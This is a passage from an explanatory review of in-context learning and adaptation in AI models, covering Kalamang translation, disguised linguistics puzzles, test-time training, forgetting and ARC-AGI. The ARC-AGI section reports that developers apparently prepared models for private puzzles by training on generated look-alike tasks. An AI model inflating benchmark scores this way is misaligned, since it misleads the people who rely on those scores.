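Two other experiments by Aycock and colleagues support this. In the first, the model had to pick the original Kalamang sentence over a version with its words in a different order. A prompt that listed the grammatical features of Kalamang and English, such as their usual word order, raised accuracy by up to 8 per cent compared with the whole book. In the second, they trained a small translation model on the book's example sentences by changing its weights. When translating into Kalamang, it came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the entire book. Being able to read the book's explanations therefore gave Gemini almost no advantage over a conventional system that saw only the examples.

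In the earlier example of expense claims, a model that moves to a second firm seems to learn more from past decisions than from the manual. That is still adaptation, but people can often also read a rule once and apply it to a case that no example covers. The grammar was hard to learn from because its author wrote it for linguists, not learners. Aycock and colleagues also chose Flash over the larger version because of cost, and both models are now old.

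Researchers still use the Kalamang test. *SIEVE* (2026) includes it but prints no sample questions, to keep them out of future training data. The grammar has been public since 2022, so each year it is harder to be confident that a new model has not already been trained on Kalamang.

### Disguising a familiar language

Linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school students, provide smaller versions of the same task. Each puzzle gives some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to find the rules and apply them to new cases. The puzzle contains all the information needed, but a model that already knows the language can answer without working out the rules.

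*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by swapping letters in 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad in ways that leave the solution intact. One of its examples is the Turkish ending that means "without", which has four forms. The puzzle below, made up for illustration, uses real Turkish words disguised with the same type of letter swap.

| Meaning | Turkish | With "without" | Disguised | With "without" |
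|---|---|---|---|---|
| house | ev | evsiz | öb | öbküd |
| salt | tuz | tuzsuz | gud | gudkud |
| money | para | parasız | lete | letekid |
| answer | cevap | cevapsız | höbel | höbelkid |
| soap | sabun | ? | kefuv | ? |

In the disguised columns, the ending is always *k*, a vowel and *d*, so the task is to predict the vowel. It is *ü* after *öb*, *u* after *gud* and *i* after *lete*, which suggests that it depends on the vowel in the word. *Höbel* has two different vowels. If the first one determined the ending, it would be *-küd*, as with *öb*, but it is *-kid*, as with *lete*, so the last vowel must determine it. The last vowel of *kefuv* is *u*, as in *gud*, so the answer is *kefuvkud*. The same steps give *sabunsuz* in Turkish, but a Turkish speaker knows that without working it out.

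The disguise must preserve vowel patterns that help solvers find the rule. In Turkish, the vowel of the ending matches the last vowel of the word in lip shape and tongue position. This puts the eight vowels into four pairs: *e* with *i*, *o* with *u*, *ö* with *ü*, and *a* with *ı* (a separate letter, *i* without a dot). The disguise may exchange whole pairs but must not break them up. Khouja and colleagues wrote such restrictions for every puzzle. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved the disguised versions.

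The test has 6,995 items, with up to six disguised versions of each puzzle. Khouja and colleagues gave it to 15 models and counted only exact answers. The best scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles and 0.48 on the disguised ones. GPT-5, which had the highest score on the disguised puzzles, got 0.81 on the easiest level and no more than 0.31 on the hardest. Scores fell most for well-known languages, dropping by 0.59 for Japanese and Finnish.

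A puzzle about Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, shows why near misses earned no credit. The word for iguana is *kahma*, and the marker *-mana-*, which means "your" when speaking to several people, goes inside the word, so "your iguana" is *kahmanama*. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*. Most of the letters are right, but the model used the wrong form of the marker and put it in the wrong place.

Models might lose points on the disguised puzzles because strange spelling makes a puzzle harder for anyone, not because they know the original language. Khouja and colleagues tested this by giving 172 people either an original or a disguised version of one of six fairly easy puzzles. The people with disguised versions did 5.7 per cent worse. On the same six puzzles, the models that reason at length before answering lost 5.8 per cent, while the average loss across all models was 8.6 per cent. So for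 the stronger models and easier puzzles, the loss may have little to do with prior knowledge of the language. The much larger falls for Japanese and Finnish are harder to explain by strange spelling.

Khouja and colleagues also obtained five new puzzles before they were published and saw a similar drop when they disguised them, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. Knowing something about the language seems to help a model even with a puzzle it can't have seen.

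They also report a stricter score, each puzzle's worst result across all its versions. GPT-5 gets only 0.29 on this measure, which they take as evidence that its reasoning is brittle. But the score is low partly because it uses the worst of seven results. If a solver's results vary a little from one attempt to the next, the worst of seven will be well below the average even when the disguise makes no difference.

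### Removing a clue

If a model works out its answer from the examples, removing an essential example should make it fail. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, tested this on 53 puzzles from the UK olympiad. For each example, they counted the questions that need a word found only in that example, and they deleted the example with the highest count. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, two questions require *hoti*, the word for "is". Only one example contains it, so a solver cannot learn the word once that example is removed.

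They told three models to rely only on the examples and to answer "N/A" if the information was missing. On the puzzles the models attempted in full form, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.747, GPT-5.4 0.433 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.397. The human average was 0.484. After the deletions, the models' scores fell only to 0.704, 0.415 and 0.311, and they rarely answered "N/A". No deletion caused GPT-5.4 to do so.

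The small drops in score are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem. If a deletion affects two questions out of ten, the score can drop by at most 0.2, and it won't drop at all if the model had already answered both incorrectly. The model can also sometimes work out the missing word, because its parts may appear separately in other examples. The count misses these cases because it treats everything between two spaces as a unit.

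Majmudar and Filatova put more weight on 21 puzzles where Gemini did at least as well after a deletion that Gemini itself had judged fatal. The score was unchanged in 14 of these, which could happen if the model had never solved the affected questions. It rose in the other seven, including from 0.70 to 0.90 on a Cherokee puzzle. They suggest that the model may have recalled the language or the published solution, since the puzzles date from 2010 to 2025. But deleting information can't help a model that relies on memory either, and they ran each version only once, so some of these gains are probably chance. The failure to answer "N/A" is the clearer finding. A model that can't tell when it has too little evidence will also judge poorly whether it has understood a new language.

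### Puzzles that nobody had seen

*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) ruled out leaked answers by testing models on the five individual puzzles from the July 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which the organisers kept secret until the contest began. Members of the olympiad's jury graded five of the AI entries by nearly the same procedure they use for students, without knowing which system had written which answer. They gave points for correct answers and for stating the rules behind them.

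Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, which would have placed it fourth among 255 contestants. The lowest gold-medal score that year was 70.0. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. Every other entry scored below 35.3, the cutoff for an honourable mention, and so did worse than half the students. One of these entries took the best answer to each task from four medium-sized open models, which was possible only because the researchers had the solutions, and it still scored only 20.3.

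Earlier studies found that leading models were weak at such puzzles. GPT-5 got less than a third of the disguised items right at the top level of the UK contest. Claude Opus 4.8 did well on puzzles written for the best young solvers in the world, which is a real change, although the two tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

A model could still know something about the languages despite the secrecy, because all five have short Wikipedia articles, some of which describe the grammar. Sánchez and colleagues therefore asked nine models to pick out a real word of each language from four options. GPT 5.6 Sol chose correctly 75 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 52.5 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. But Claude did better on the puzzles, with an automatic score of 75.1 to GPT's 52.2, so knowing more of the words evidently did not make a model the better solver.

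They also removed the name of each language and the background about its speakers. Claude's score fell by 3.0 points and GPT's by 5.6. The uncertainty range for Claude runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 10, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit from prior knowledge. Scores fell clearly in only one of the five languages, Yélî Dnye, which is spoken on an island in Papua New Guinea. They left the words themselves unchanged, whereas Khouja and colleagues disguised them.

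The jury's comments show a difference between the models and the students that isn't visible in the scores. Students tended to build one compact analysis that explained the whole puzzle. Models more often worked from one question to the next and sometimes contradicted themselves. In the Yélî Dnye puzzle, Gemini began with a false theory, that the names of objects come from colour words by doubling, but gave the correct account when asked directly in a later question how the colour words arise. The test encouraged working question by question because it required a separate explanation each time. No model identified a small marker, *-a-*, that appears in Komnzo verbs about the more distant past, though some students did.

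Sánchez and colleagues also ran an open competition for small models, with a limit of 30 minutes on a single modest chip. The winning team more than doubled the organisers' baseline score, from 9.4 to 19.8, by changing how they ran the same 14-billion-weight model. For example, they switched off a setting that discourages repeated characters, which are common in some of these languages. These changes didn't teach the model any linguistics, so part of a low score can come from how a model is run rather than from a failure to find the rules.

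The competition entries also performed unevenly. They did best at translating from Komnzo into English, but all of the top ten scored zero for exact answers when translating into Komnzo. A solver can get the gist of a sentence from a few recognised pieces and a sense of what people usually say, but producing a Komnzo verb requires every piece in the right form and order. A test of comprehension alone would therefore have overestimated how much of the language these systems had learned.

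Claude's result is strong evidence of in-context learning with little help from memory of the particular language, but weaker evidence of one general ability to learn, because models have read many grammars and the rules of the world's languages resemble each other. A model that knows that verbs often mark tense and that endings often depend on vowels already knows some of what to look for. People who train on old olympiad papers learn to look for the same things, and Sánchez and colleagues found that models largely struggled with the same parts as students.

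### Concepts shared across languages

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it stores a separate version of each fact for every language. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic broke the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Mostly the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and other features, specific to each language, determined the language of the answer.

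When they then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model produced a word similar to "small" in each language. This shows that the shared features help cause the answer. Anthropic also reported that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

This kind of sharing explains how a model can learn something from English text and use it in French. This generalisation would be hard to explain if the model had learned each language as a separate skill. But all three languages have enormous amounts of training text, including many translations of the same material. The finding therefore doesn't show how a model handles Kalamang, for which it would first have to connect new words to the features it already has.

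In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how models organise concepts within English. They gave LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. The model was right 79.5 per cent of the time with one worked example in its input, and 89.5 per cent with 24. They also tried to mislead it by pairing the description with a nonsense label. With only that example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it gave the real word more often, so it was doing more than copying from its input.

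For each set of examples, Xu and colleagues recorded which concepts the model treated as similar. These similarities hardly changed once the input held 24 or more examples. Their correlation with people's similarity ratings for pairs of words was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives every word a single fixed position.

They then compared LLaMA3-70B with other open models. Those that arranged concepts more like LLaMA3-70B tended to do better on a range of comprehension and reasoning tests, with a correlation of 0.83. This could support the shared-ability reading, since a single property of a model predicts its results on many tasks. It could also reflect size and training, since models with more weights and more training text tended to resemble LLaMA3-70B more closely, and such models do better at most things. Testing whether the arrangement itself improves comprehension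 would require altering it, as Lindsey and colleagues did with opposites, and seeing whether the scores change.

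## How a trained system adapts

The ways a trained system can adapt differ most in what remains when the task ends. When Gemini translated Kalamang using a grammar book, the book changed its behaviour without changing its weights. Other methods change some weights for a few minutes, keep a record outside the model, or alter the model permanently.

| Method | What changes | What remains afterwards |
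|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The model's input | Nothing, unless software saves the input |
| Test-time training | Usually a small set of added weights | Nothing, if the developer discards them |
| Notes and summaries | Files outside the model | The files |
| Continual learning | The model's lasting weights | The new learning, and any damage to earlier skills |

### Learning from the input

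Suppose a prompt contains "2 → 7, 4 → 11, 9 → ?". The rule is to double the number and add 3, so the answer is 21. There are two main accounts of how a model with fixed weights finds that answer.

On one account, the model already knows many rules from training and uses the examples to select among them. In the ideal case it follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{rule}) \times P(\text{examples} \mid \text{rule}).$$

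Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.6 for "add 5", 0.3 for "triple and add 1" and 0.1 for "double and add 3". The first example fits all three rules, so the model still favours "add 5" and would answer 14. For the second example's input, 4, the rules predict 9, 13 and 11. The output is 11, so only "double and add 3" remains, though it began as the least likely rule, and the model's answer changes to 21.

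On the other account, the network runs a learning procedure as it processes the input. It could calculate the slope, $(11-7)/(4-2) = 2$, and then the constant, $7 - 2 \times 2 = 3$. Or it could start with a poor guess and reduce the error from layer to layer, much as training does, but hold its estimates in temporary activity. Such a network could also handle a rule that may not have appeared in its training, such as "multiply by 2.7 and subtract 0.4".

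Some of the evidence for selection comes from experiments with wrongly labeled examples. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that a model's performance depends surprisingly little on whether the labels in its examples are correct, and more on the format and the kind of inputs shown. Wrong labels should badly hurt performance if the model learns the rule from them, but they may do little harm if the examples only help it select a task it has already learned.

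As evidence for the other account, that models learn from their input, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) cites research in which networks behave as if they were fitting a linear model or taking steps of gradient descent. This shows what such networks can do, but not that language models do the same with ordinary text. The Kalamang result is more direct evidence that a model can learn from its input, because a model can't select vocabulary it never stored. The task of translating with a word list may still have been familiar, though.

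Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested the strict, Bayesian form of selection. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on problems where a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. A Bayesian player's choices would satisfy two conditions:

- The order of past results makes no difference, since the machines themselves don't change.
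- Imagining more results, drawn from the player's own predictions, leaves its choice probabilities the same on average. If it now picks a machine 70 per cent of the time, an imagined result might move that to 90 or 50, but the average stays at 70.

The networks consistently violated the first condition, and the versions that could also predict payouts violated the second. They did so even when they made decisions about as well as a standard Bayesian method. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also violated the second condition. So a network can adapt well without weighing the evidence exactly, though it may still be selecting approximately.

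The two accounts also overlap. If the rules available to a model include every straight line, then selecting the best line is the same computation as fitting one. General learning depends on how wide the range of possible rules is, which in turn depends on the training.

### Learning to explore with fixed weights

In the number example, someone else supplied the evidence. A system in an unfamiliar environment has to collect its own by trying actions and seeing which earn a reward. If it improves this way with its weights fixed, researchers call the process in-context reinforcement learning.

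*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes AdA, an agent trained to adapt to new tasks in a simulated 3D world. Each task has a goal and its own rules about objects. For example, when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube might appear. The agent often can't see these rules, so it has to discover them.

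The training worked as follows:

1. Software chose a task from a pool of up to 25 billion, favouring those at the edge of what the agent could do.
2. The agent attempted the task between one and six times, for 10 to 40 seconds each. The world reset after every attempt, but the agent's memory of earlier attempts did not.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the weights according to the rewards.
4. The agent's memory was wiped and a new task began.

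No fixed sequence of moves does well across so many tasks. An agent that uses an early attempt to test objects can gain more in later attempts than it loses in that one, so training tends to produce weights that make the agent explore, remember what happened and use it. After training, the weights stay fixed and the agent adapts through its memory alone.

AdA improved with more attempts on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks of the same general kind. It kept improving with up to 13 attempts, although it had never had more than six in training. In one task, it first tried different pairs of objects, sometimes reaching a dead end, and on later attempts collected the right pair more efficiently. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved about as quickly per attempt as human players did, though the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

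People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't, and such situations were extremely rare in its training. Its learning procedure worked on billions of possible tasks, but apparently only within the range its training had covered. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks also produced a better agent than training on a pool of 200 million.

Other methods train the network on stored records instead of its own trial and error. In algorithm distillation, a transformer trains on records of another algorithm improving at a task and learns to continue that improvement. Another method trains the network to predict the best action from a record of earlier actions and rewards.

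Language models can also receive a record of their past attempts and scores as text, and they often do better as the record grows. Kwon and colleagues tested whether the scores cause this improvement. They had Qwen-3.5-9B, a nine-billion-weight model, attempt programming problems up to 50 times and simulated science tasks up to 10 times, adding each attempt and its score to the input. When they reversed the scores, so that the worst attempts looked best, the model still did much better than it did with no record. Randomizing or removing the scores made little difference.

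They then fixed the record and tested six small and mid-range models on 60 programming problems. Having a record improved results in 147 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, but true scores beat both random and reversed ones in only 14 of those. That count may be too low, because ties count as no benefit, and a model that fully solves a problem under every condition produces a tie.

In a further test of how the models used the record, 16.3 per cent of Qwen's programs matched one of ten stored attempts when it had not seen them, and 34.3 per cent did when the attempts were in its input. When the attempts were shown without scores, Qwen became more likely to repeat even the worst one. True scores moved it towards the best attempt, but Kwon and colleagues estimated that they had only about 14 per cent as much effect as showing the attempt at all.

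These models were mostly imitating their past attempts. They had not been trained like AdA, which had only rewards to guide it to what worked, and larger models may make more use of scores. But improvement over repeated attempts does not by itself show that a model is learning from success and failure.

Run and Ding identify a similar gap in tests of agents. Most tests check whether an agent handles new tasks or benefits from a longer history while the rules stay the same. If the rules change, part of the history becomes misleading. Run and Ding judge each item in the input by how much it improves the agent's decisions under the current rules. For example, a record of an approved hotel claim improves decisions until the firm cuts its limit, worsens them afterwards, and improves them again if the firm restores the old limit. A record's age and its similarity to the current claim therefore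 don't reliably show whether it will help.

### Training on the test's own examples

Test-time training uses a task's examples to change some of the model's weights before it answers. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied it to the puzzles in Chollet's ARC, each of which shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks the solver to apply the same change to a new grid. For each puzzle, their method has four steps:

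1. Make practice tasks. Hide one example's answer and ask for it on the basis of the others, then repeat this for each example. Flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids produces more practice tasks, up to 250 in all.
2. Attach a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to the model and train it briefly on these tasks.
3. Have the updated model solve several flipped or rotated versions of the real question, convert the answers back and take a vote.
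4. Discard the adapter and start the next puzzle from the original model.

This raised an eight-billion-weight model's success rate on the public ARC puzzles from 18.3 to 47.1 per cent. Both training and voting contributed to the result. In tests with a smaller model on 80 puzzles, leaving out the flips and other transformations more than halved the number solved. Training on each example separately, rather than on practice tasks that also showed the other examples, reduced it by 38 per cent.

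The method also relied on earlier training and human choices. Akyürek and colleagues had already trained the model on artificial puzzles of the same type, and a person chose flips and rotations because they preserve the rules of most grid puzzles. The public puzzles may also have been in the model's original training data.

BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult language and reasoning tasks, is a fairer test of whether the method works more widely, because the experiments on it used no such preparation or transformations. With ten examples per task, accuracy was 50.5 per cent when the model only read the examples and 57.8 per cent when it also trained on them. The gains were largest on tasks with a regular pattern, such as matching brackets, but accuracy fell from 85.7 to 80.4 per cent on a task that involves evaluating logical expressions step by step.

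The BIG-Bench Hard result suggests that a model doesn't learn everything useful from examples just by reading them. But test-time training takes longer. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) reports an average of 51 seconds per ARC puzzle on one consumer graphics card, and nothing learned on one puzzle carries over to the next.

### Notes and summaries

Software can give a model with fixed weights a lasting memory by saving text and adding it to the model's input later. After an attempt at a task, the model writes a note such as "claims over £20 need a receipt". The software saves the note to a file, searches the file when a similar task comes up and adds the relevant notes to the input. In Reflexion, the model writes a short reflection on each attempt. Other systems store the attempts themselves or general lessons drawn from several of them.

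Compaction deals with a single task whose history becomes too long for the input. When the history approaches the limit, the model or the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The model then continues from the summary and the most recent events.

A summary has to leave out details before it is clear which ones will matter. After 200 expense claims, a model might reduce the history to "the hotel limit is £150". If claims for £140 are then rejected, the model needs the date one was last approved, which the summary omits. Keeping the full record in a file helps only if the model checks it.

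Notes can make a system much better at a job without making the model a better learner, because the software around the model may do much of the work of choosing, saving and finding them.

### Why lasting learning is harder

The obvious alternative is to keep training the model on the data it encounters in use. But the model uses the same weights for every skill, so training it on something new can damage skills it already has. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen in a model with only two weights.

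Suppose a model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Task A requires an output of 2 for the input $(1,1)$, and training on it has set $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. Task B requires 3 for the input $(1,0)$. Training on B alone raises $w_1$ to 3 but leaves $w_2$ at 1, because $x_2$ is zero. The model now outputs 4 on task A instead of 2. The weights $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$ would satisfy both tasks, but B's data provides no signal to lower $w_2$.

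Mixing old examples into the new training usually helps preserve earlier skills, because the system is then also corrected for errors on those examples. But someone has to store the examples, choose among them and pay for the extra training. A company that adapts another firm's model generally doesn't have the original data.

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks. In one sequence, each task was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. With standard methods, the networks gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. Repeatedly resetting a small fraction of little-used units at random kept the networks able to learn. These networks were much smaller than today's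 language models and were trained differently, so the result doesn't show how large the risk is for language models.

An average score can hide forgetting in a language model, since a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others gets the same score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2026) therefore compared answers question by question before and after training, and corrected for lucky guesses. Across nearly 30 pairs of models, the share of questions that went from right to wrong was mostly low to moderate (moderate means 10 to 20 per cent). Forgetting was greatest on questions about culture and factual knowledge, while training in reasoning brought large gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models generally forgot less.

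A model that gives a wrong answer after training may still have the relevant knowledge. One mathematics model in the study seemed to forget a great deal, mainly because it stopped following the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on legal or medical material and measured changes in reasoning, behaviour and reliability as well as factual knowledge. After legal training, one 80-billion-weight model did slightly better on a standard test of knowledge, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4 per cent. Under matched conditions, fine-tuning on example answers caused an average decline of 12.7 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for training on pairs of better and worse answers.

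Some changes Thede and colleagues count as forgetting, such as shorter answers, are a loss only if users wanted the old style. They also tried to prevent forgetting by training only a small adapter or by blending the new weights with the old ones. Both methods preserved more of the earlier abilities but reduced the gains in law, because they limited how far the model could change.

Both studies examined large, planned rounds of training. A model that learned from its work every day would face the same problem repeatedly, with less control over the data.

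### Attempts at continual learning

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training material. Their system, SEAL, gives the model a passage and asks it to write out the passage's implications. The model then trains on those statements and answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing the kinds of statements that lead to the highest accuracy on those questions.

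| What a seven-billion-weight model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own statements, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| SEAL | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so a weight update seems to need the same fact in several forms. SEAL learned to produce those forms slightly better than a much stronger model did. But when Zweiger and colleagues gave it one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell. Checking each update during training took 30 to 45 seconds and required questions with known answers for every passage. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that tests each update for forgetting and can reject it or scale it down.

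*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes changing the design of the network. It treats a model as a set of learning processes nested inside one another, each with its own flow of information, and replaces the usual division between short-term and long-term memory with a continuous range. It reports "promising results" for HOPE, a module built this way, in language modelling, continual learning and tasks with long inputs. These results do not establish whether the design would prevent forgetting in a leading model that worked for months.

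In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other US universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of its own weights directly, without any training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The newspaper found no independent replication.

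It also describes an experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Such a large gain from such a small change suggests that the small model already had much of the ability but was not using it. An update can therefore succeed without teaching a model anything new, and a model can also answer wrongly without having forgotten anything.

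### Whether notes can replace weight updates

If a model could do everything it needs with notes and a long input, forgetting and loss of plasticity would matter much less. Notes are practical because a firm can read, correct and delete them, and one model can serve many firms with a separate file for each. Adding a note also leaves the model's other skills intact.

Notes also work better for exact facts. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that their model could fully understand when it had them in its input, but even after the best updates, it could not answer more than half the questions from memory. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Georgia Tech found something similar with Synapse, which trains models on articles and questions about invented future events. With one model, Synapse answered 73.7 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 63.3 per cent for one of the best alternatives,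 and it was especially good at connecting several events. But the updated models sometimes got precise figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and searching a database still worked better for finding them.

The argument for changing the weights is that some knowledge is hard to write down or to apply from written notes. Patel's biologist can recognise a macrophage but might struggle to explain how in a note. Even with a written explanation, a model may not be able to apply it. Grammatical explanations of Kalamang, for example, helped Gemini much less than the examples did. A model also has to process its notes again for every task, and a firm's full history can exceed any input limit.

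The BIG-Bench Hard experiment also supports this side, since training the model on examples it could already read still raised its accuracy. The gain was greatest where the examples shared a pattern, as one would expect if weight updates are better for learning a skill and notes are better for storing a fact.

The model in that experiment had only eight billion weights, and a stronger model might learn the pattern just by reading. Whether notes are enough therefore depends on how much of a job consists of patterns that even a strong model can't pick up from its input. Ten examples of a test question can't settle that, and a better experiment would give two copies of a strong model the same job for several months, one with notes and the other with notes and weight updates, and compare them on cases the notes don't cover.

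## Tests in unfamiliar environments: the ARC-AGI series

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. He based them on his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he and Mike Knoop founded, now runs them. The first two versions are puzzles with a few worked examples, while the third is a set of games with no examples or instructions. Leading models' scores on the games rose from below 1 per cent to 100 per cent between March and November 2026.

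### Puzzles with a few examples

ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019. In each task, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 cells on a side, and has to find the rule that turns the input into the output. In an invented example, the first input has three grey shapes, and the output is the same except that the largest shape is red. The second pair has five grey shapes, and again the largest turns red. The solver then gets a new input with four shapes and has to produce the whole output grid. Language models receive the grids as rows of numbers instead of the coloured squares that people see.

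ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but has rules with several steps or with symbols to interpret. For example, a small key in the corner of the grid might show how the colour of each shape depends on its number of holes. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take an average of about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task. Two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). At least two untrained testers solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, but up to ten people tried each one, so a typical person may fail many of them.

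Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20 per cent with software that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Test-time training raised the best competition score to 53.5 per cent in 2024. Language models that answered without reasoning at length scored poorly throughout. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length, were the first to do better.

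ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for a much shorter time. ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and several models have since scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1.

### How a developer could prepare for private puzzles

ARC Prize kept the official test tasks secret, but it believes that frontier models had nevertheless seen enough similar tasks to need little adaptation. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could bring this about:

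1. A model invents new tasks in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them, and software checks the answers.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process.

This can yield millions of tasks. If the private tasks come from the same distribution as the public ones, most of them will then closely resemble tasks in the training data.

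The evidence that this happened comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or say which number stood for which colour, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the code ARC uses. The model must have been trained on ARC material. But it could have picked up the code from the public tasks and discussions of them, without anyone having generated practice tasks, and ARC Prize itself acknowledges that the material may have been included incidentally. The use of the code therefore shows that the model recognised the format, but not how much practice it had.

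ARC Prize also drew a wider conclusion, close to the separate-skills reading. It argued that reasoning models can automate a kind of work only if they already know the subject well and their answers can be checked exactly. It said human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 meet both conditions once a developer has generated enough tasks, so high scores on them fit the argument. With the third version, ARC Prize tried to make such preparation much harder.

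### Games without instructions

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game accepts some of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. A model is told in its prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning.

In an invented game, pressing a key might move a blue block one cell to the right. When the block touches a yellow bar, the bar gets shorter, and the level ends when the yellow bar is as short as a grey one in the corner. Before it can plan a route, the player has to discover by trial and error that it controls the blue block and that touching the yellow bar shortens it. It also has to guess that the grey bar is a target, because nothing on the screen labels it as one. The next level might add a wall that moves every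 time the yellow bar shrinks.

The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" so that players would rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, that one thing can be inside another and that unsupported things fall. The first level is easy and teaches the basic interaction, while later levels combine what the player has learned. To rule out lucky guesses, the designers checked that a million random steps would not complete any level after the first.

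They also had a practical test for whether two games were different enough. The games had too much in common if a single program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. This follows Chollet's practice of measuring knowledge by program length.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for competitions. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. ARC-AGI-3's private games are also harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics, so practising on the public set should help less.

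### Scoring by the number of actions

A player that tries everything will eventually complete many levels, so ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions it needs. If a person needs $h$ actions for a level and the AI system needs $a$, the score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2 .$$

Suppose the human figure is 10. A system that takes 20 actions gets $(10/20)^2 = 25$ per cent, and one that takes 100 gets $(10/100)^2 = 1$ per cent. The second case is only an illustration, because official runs stop at five times the human figure. The system would run out of actions at 50 and get nothing. The cap prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from hiding failures elsewhere. (The paper's text puts the maximum for a level at 115 per cent, although the formula, which squares the ratio after capping it, gives about 132.)

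Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores $6/15$, or 40 per cent. One that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent. The final result is the average over all games, and it can't exceed 100 per cent because each game's score is capped at the weighted share of levels completed. A total of 60 per cent may therefore come from extra actions, unfinished games or both.

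To set the human baseline, ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game once, without instructions. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did. The test includes only games that at least two of the ten completed.

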